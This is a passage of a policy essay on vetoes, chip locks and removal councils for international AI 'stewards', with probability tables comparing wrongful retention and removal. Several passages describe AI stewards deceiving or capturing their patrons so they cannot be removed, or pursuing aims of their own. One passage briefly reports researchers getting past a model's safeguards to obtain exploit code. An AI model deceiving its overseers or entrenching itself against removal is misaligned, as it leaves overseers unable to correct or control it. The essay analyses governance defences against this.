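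| Approvers needed to extend the old rules | What the agency's patron can do alone | What one hostile approver can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| One | Keep the agency in charge indefinitely | Nothing |
| A majority | Nothing without allies | Nothing without allies |
| All | Nothing, if another approver refuses | Shut down the agency's chips, and everyone else's |

Aarne and Petrie discuss all three settings and are wary of the last, because any approver could hold the whole industry hostage. But they note that some people might welcome it as a way to ensure AI development continues only with every major power's consent. For removal, a majority looks like the best compromise, although with only three approvers, two could gang up on the third. If one signature were enough, a patron could publicly agree to new rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

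The report describes another mechanism that would favour patrons even more. Chips could need an operating licence, which any one of several major states might be able to grant. As intended, this would stop a single government from disabling the chips of people it dislikes. But it would also let a single friendly government keep a bad steward's chips running, even if all the other states refused a licence.

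With either mechanism, the default would take effect on the chips whether or not anyone recognised it. When UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025, Russia and China declined to apply them. A patron could not do the same with a locked chip unless it knew how to break the lock. The chips might also fall back on a permanent "baseline" set of rules instead of shutting down. These rules would still allow models already approved as safe, so they would replace much of what a caretaker would do. Aarne and Petrie warn that this would be very hard to build into early versions, and that major states would not accept being shut out of advanced research indefinitely.

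The greatest risk is that a state secretly finds a way round the restrictions. It could then refuse to sign any new rules, leaving its rivals' chips restricted while its own ran freely. If extensions needed every signature, it could shut down its rivals' chips by withholding its own. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of falling so far behind might make such an agreement unacceptable to many important states.

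## Whether vetoes would protect the stewards most in need of removal

The two-member council, the weighted votes and the chip keys in these drafts all let at least one leading AI power keep a steward that the other members want to dismiss. If great powers used this power at random, it would protect good and bad stewards alike. The more serious worry is that they would use it most reliably for the worst ones. The reasoning has three steps:

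1. The most powerful stewards sit in great powers or work for them.
2. The more a steward favours its patron at other states' expense, the more the patron gains by keeping it.
3. A patron is therefore likeliest to veto a removal when other states need it most.

AI is already concentrated in this way. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. An international agency would face the same problem, since it would have to house its chips in some country.

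The link between a patron's gain and its vote is less certain. Let *g* be what the patron gains from the steward's favours, *d* the damage the steward does to the patron, and *c* the political damage the patron suffers by casting a veto. The patron vetoes the removal if *g* > *d* + *c*. As the steward favours its patron more, *g* rises, but so does *c*, because other states protest more and may retaliate. The argument holds only if *g* rises faster than *c*.

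By 1977, protecting South Africa had become damaging enough that its three patrons accepted an arms embargo, though they later vetoed measures that would have hurt them more. An AI steward could offer its patron much more than arms sales and uranium, perhaps a lasting military lead. The patron may also suffer little political damage, because a steward that holds the logs can keep the evidence in dispute, which lets the patron claim that nobody has proved the case.

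A veto is still poor evidence that a steward is bad, because the same patron would block a hostile majority that attacked a steward for treating everyone fairly.

### Four kinds of failing steward

The argument is strongest for a steward that serves its patron against other states, like the agency in the opening story. The patron gains from the conduct that the other states want to stop, and suffers little damage from it.

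Such a steward may also be taking risks that endanger its patron, for example by rushing out systems that it cannot control. A calculation by Aarne and Petrie suggests how much danger a patron might accept. In their model, two great powers have agreed to limit AI, and each considers breaking the agreement to win the race. They give the existing balance of power a value of 1, and both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. Cheating pays if

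*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* > 1,

where *W* is the value of winning, *p* the probability of a catastrophe, and *q* the chance of winning for the state that cheats first.

The same formula can describe a patron deciding whether to keep a reckless steward that might win it a dominant position. If *q* is 75% and the patron values dominance at 1.5 times the existing balance, it should dismiss the steward once it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above about 11%. If it values dominance at twice the balance, the threshold rises to 33%. Shared danger therefore weakens a patron's loyalty only if the patron believes the danger is large, and the more a government values dominance, the larger the danger it must perceive.

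The argument is also strong when the steward is itself a veto-holding state. It gains everything a patron would, without relying on another government's loyalty. A recusal rule could take away its vote, but the state would still have its army and its data centres. Abolishing the veto would change the state's legal position more than its practical one, as the American trusteeship in the Pacific suggests.

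If a steward is merely incompetent and its systems fail equally in every country, *g* is close to zero and no veto-holder has much reason to accept the embarrassment of saving it. But a vote to remove the steward is also a choice between it and its probable successor. Washington might prefer a clumsy agency to a capable one with close ties to Beijing, and Beijing might prefer it to a capable one with close ties to Washington. Either could then veto the dismissal of an agency that both thought useless. This danger would be smaller if the council had already agreed on a neutral successor.

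In national politics, policy becomes harder to change when more actors can block a change or when their preferences lie further apart, as George Tsebelis shows in *Veto Players*. He also links this policy stability to greater independence for judges and bureaucrats. An AI steward whose five supervisors could not agree on a correction would have similar freedom, even if none of the five was its patron.

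A veto is unlikely to protect a steward that defies its patron. If a company refuses its home government's orders, or its AI systems start pursuing aims of their own, the government is in danger too and will probably be the first to want the company removed. A rival state might offer to veto the removal in return for the company's secrets, but that would not help much if the company's chips were in its home country.

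The exceptions are stewards that have captured or deceived their patrons. A steward could capture its patron, for instance, by making the patron's army and tax office so dependent on its systems that the government won't risk losing them. On deception, Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that people can delegate power safely only if they can monitor whoever holds it, judge the results and take the power back. An AI system far more capable than its overseers may understand them much better than they understand it. Ministers who rely on such a system for their briefings could veto its removal in good faith while it worked against them.

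Rost adds that using the power of override should not require abilities greater than the overseers have. A removal council's inspectors would therefore need to be able to check the evidence without using the steward's systems.

### The American order of June 2026

A recent dispute shows how much a home state can do without any council. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of one AI model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it, to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

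On 12 June the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from both versions. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

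Other governments could do little except ask for access. Britain spent a weekend lobbying for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). President Macron of France explored access through "trusted partners" at the G7 summit in Évian (Bloomberg Government, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*, 2026). Both countries' UN Security Council vetoes gave them no say in an American export rule. Axios reported on 2 July that the administration was still blocking allies from the most powerful models (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

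This was a suspension of service, not a removal, since Anthropic kept its models and staff. It also may not have been aimed at foreigners, since the models stopped working in the United States as well as in France and Japan. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the government was probably attempting a safety measure with the wrong legal tool, export controls, which were the only one immediately available. Whatever the motive, the US government could stop the service within hours, while the British and French governments could neither stop nor restart it.

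The order may also have been a mistake. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The Next Web reports that export lawyers doubted whether the controls could lawfully cover a model that people use over the internet. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the action may have been legitimate, but finds little reason to give the administration the benefit of the doubt, noting that it had been in a legal fight with the company since February. A home state acting alone can therefore do the equivalent of wrongly removing a steward, and no other member can object.

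A government with this power can make a defiant steward more useful to itself instead of dismissing it. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the government had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress calls this de facto licensing, and fears that a president could secretly demand political changes to a model before allowing its release.

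The rules were still secret in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was unknown whether they prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If a home state can pressure a company in private, a steward that at first defies that state may end up serving it against other states. The home state would then have a reason to veto the steward's removal.

### The best case for the veto

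The order also supports one of the main arguments for vetoes, that a removal depends on states with the power to carry it out. Maggi and Morelli (2003) modeled this problem in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*. Most models of voting assume that members will obey the result, but theirs assumes that nobody can force sovereign countries to comply, so a voting rule works only if members choose to follow it. Under this assumption, they found that unanimity is the best rule in a wide range of cases. The intuition is that a state that voted for a decision will usually help carry it out, while a state that lost the vote may not.

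Their result does not automatically justify giving vetoes to a few great powers. But in *Optimal voting rules for international organizations*, the economist Johann Caro-Burnett modelled countries that differ from one another and applied the model to the United Nations. In many cases, the best arrangement gave voting power to only some members.

Removing an AI steward may not require help from all five veto-holders. If a steward's data centres are all in the United States, American police and power companies have to cooperate, but Russian ones do not. The need for enforcement is therefore a reason to give a veto to the host state, but not to Russia. The host is also the state most likely to be the steward's patron, so the best argument for a veto applies most strongly to the member most likely to misuse it. Russia might still refuse to join the treaty without a veto, but that is an argument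 about participation rather than enforcement.

Vetoes can also prevent wrongful removal. A vote to dismiss an AI steward may decide who controls the most powerful technology in the world, so a majority might dismiss a fair steward to appoint one that would serve its own interests. When states voted to remove José Bustani as head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in 2002, only an international post was at stake. A new AI steward would receive its predecessor's models and data centres, and might use them to make sure that no later vote went against it. One honest veto-holder could prevent this by blocking the original dismissal.

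This is a strong argument, but wrongly keeping a steward can be just as permanent. A bad steward that survives one vote can use the time before the next to make itself harder to remove. It could help its patron pull further ahead, or persuade more governments to depend on it.

A treaty could also make a wrongful removal less rewarding, which would weaken the case for a veto. Under Forethought's plan, unlocking the encrypted model would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders. This rule is a safeguard against the United States, but it would also hinder a narrow majority that wanted to seize the model. The treaty could also require a dismissed steward's systems to go to a neutral caretaker, so that the majority would not immediately control the steward's AI.

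The shut-off switches in the same plan could offer a way round a veto if each of the nine founders could use them alone. Any founder could then stop a bad steward without a vote, but could also stop a good one. If each founder had an independent 5% chance of wrongly shutting down the project in a given year, the project would have only a 63% chance of avoiding a wrongful shutdown that year.

### An illustrative model

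A small model makes the two errors easier to compare. Its probabilities are guesses, so the differences between its results matter more than the results themselves.

Suppose a steward has failed and removing it requires the consent of five veto-holders, each of which independently has a 20% chance of objecting. If all other necessary votes are secured, the chance that nobody objects is 0.8⁵, so removal passes 33% of the time. On a council of two, like the one MIRI proposes, it passes 64% of the time. If one veto-holder is a patron of the steward and always objects, removal never passes, whatever the size of the council.

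The chance of an objection also depends on how the steward has failed. The next table gives one set of guesses for the four kinds of failure.

| Failing steward | Chance that each veto-holder objects to removal | Removal passes |
|---|---|---|
| Defies its patron | 0.05 for all five | 77% |
| Incompetent | 0.2 for all five | 33% |
| Serves its patron against others | 0.9 for the patron, 0.05 for each of the other four | 8% |
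| Is itself a veto-holding state | 1 for the steward, 0.05 for each of the other four | 0% |

The four outsiders are more willing to dismiss a steward that serves its patron than an incompetent one, but the one serving its patron is only about a quarter as likely to be removed. If that steward had deceived its patron, the figures in the first row would be closer to those in the third.

Suppose that a steward's authority lapses unless all five members renew it, and that each member independently has a 10% chance of refusing to renew a good steward, perhaps because it wants a concession. A good steward would then survive a single renewal 59% of the time. If renewals were yearly, it would last five years only 7% of the time.

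The next table compares three rules for a single vote. In the first results column, the steward is bad, one of the five members is its committed patron, and each of the other four judges it correctly 80% of the time. In the second, the steward is good, and each of the five members judges it correctly 90% of the time.

| Rule | Wrongful retention: a bad steward with a patron stays | Wrongful removal: a good steward goes |
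|---|---|---|
| The steward stays unless all five vote to remove it | 100% | 0.001% |
| The steward goes unless all five renew it | 0.2% | 41% |
| The steward goes unless three of the five renew it | 18% | 0.9% |

If stewards had to leave unless the council voted to keep them, and members could still veto that vote, the council would almost never keep a bad steward but would often remove a good one. A majority vote does fairly well at avoiding both errors, because a few members' mistakes rarely decide the result.

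This advantage depends on members voting independently, so that knowing how one voted tells you nothing about how another will vote. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) explains that a majority can reach the truth from many weak but independent judgements, but that this is no longer guaranteed when the judgements are connected. If three of the five members always vote together, a good steward loses its position 10% of the time under the majority rule, instead of 0.9%. If those three want the steward's systems for themselves, they remove it every time, which is the seizure that defenders of the veto fear.

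Blocs can make a council with vetoes more or less likely to act. In the table below, only the correlation between members' votes changes. Each member still objects to removing a bad steward with probability 0.2 and refuses to renew a good one with probability 0.1.

| How the five members vote | Removal of a bad steward passes | A good steward survives one renewal |
|---|---|---|
| No two ever object or refuse at the same time | 0% | 50% |
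| Independently | 33% | 59% |
| In two blocs, independent of each other | 64% | 81% |
| All alike | 80% | 90% |

When members vote alike, the council has fewer separate opinions that could block a decision. Two solid blocs behave like a council of two.

The top row shows what happens when the members are rivals. Each member objects in only a fifth of cases, but no two object in the same case, so each case has exactly one objector and no removal passes. Something like this could happen if each great power reliably protected its own companies and nobody else's.

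A member's votes can also be connected over time. The 7% chance of surviving five renewals assumes that members decide afresh each time. If their attitudes never changed, a steward that passed its first renewal would pass them all, so the chance of surviving five would be the same as the chance of surviving one, 59%. The true chance is probably in between, because some disputes last for years while others end with a change of government.

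Requiring two vetoes to block a removal would help if the steward had only one committed patron on the council. If the other four members each vetoed independently with probability 0.2, the removal would pass 41% of the time. It would never pass if the patron had one reliable ally on the council.

Researchers have long measured voting power with models of this kind. One measure, the Coleman index, is the chance that a proposal passes if every combination of yes and no votes is equally likely. *Voting in the European Union* calls it the "power of collectivity to act". Ignoring abstentions, the index is 2.6% for the UN Security Council. It would be 30% if any nine of the fifteen members could pass a proposal. By this measure, vetoes make the Council less than a tenth as likely to act.

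Real members do not vote at random. *Influence in Weighted Committees* (2019) notes that indices of voting power have obvious shortcomings, and that the widely used Penrose-Banzhaf index assumes members vote independently. In *Voting Power of Teams Working Together*, Zwillinger (2013) extended that index to groups whose members tend to vote together, such as the parties in the US Senate. A similar extension would suit a council where allies often vote as a bloc.

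The indices also differ on how much more power a permanent member has than an elected one. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) reports ratios of about 100 to 1, 10 to 1 and 2.5 to 1. The lowest ratio comes from the Deegan-Packel index, which considers only the smallest groups that can pass a resolution. Each group contains all five permanent members and four of the ten elected ones, so an elected member appears in 40% of the groups. Abe warns that critics of a voting rule can choose the index that makes power look concentrated, while its supporters choose another.

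These ratios combine a member's power to help pass a resolution with its power to block one, so none of them directly measures the power to save a steward from removal.
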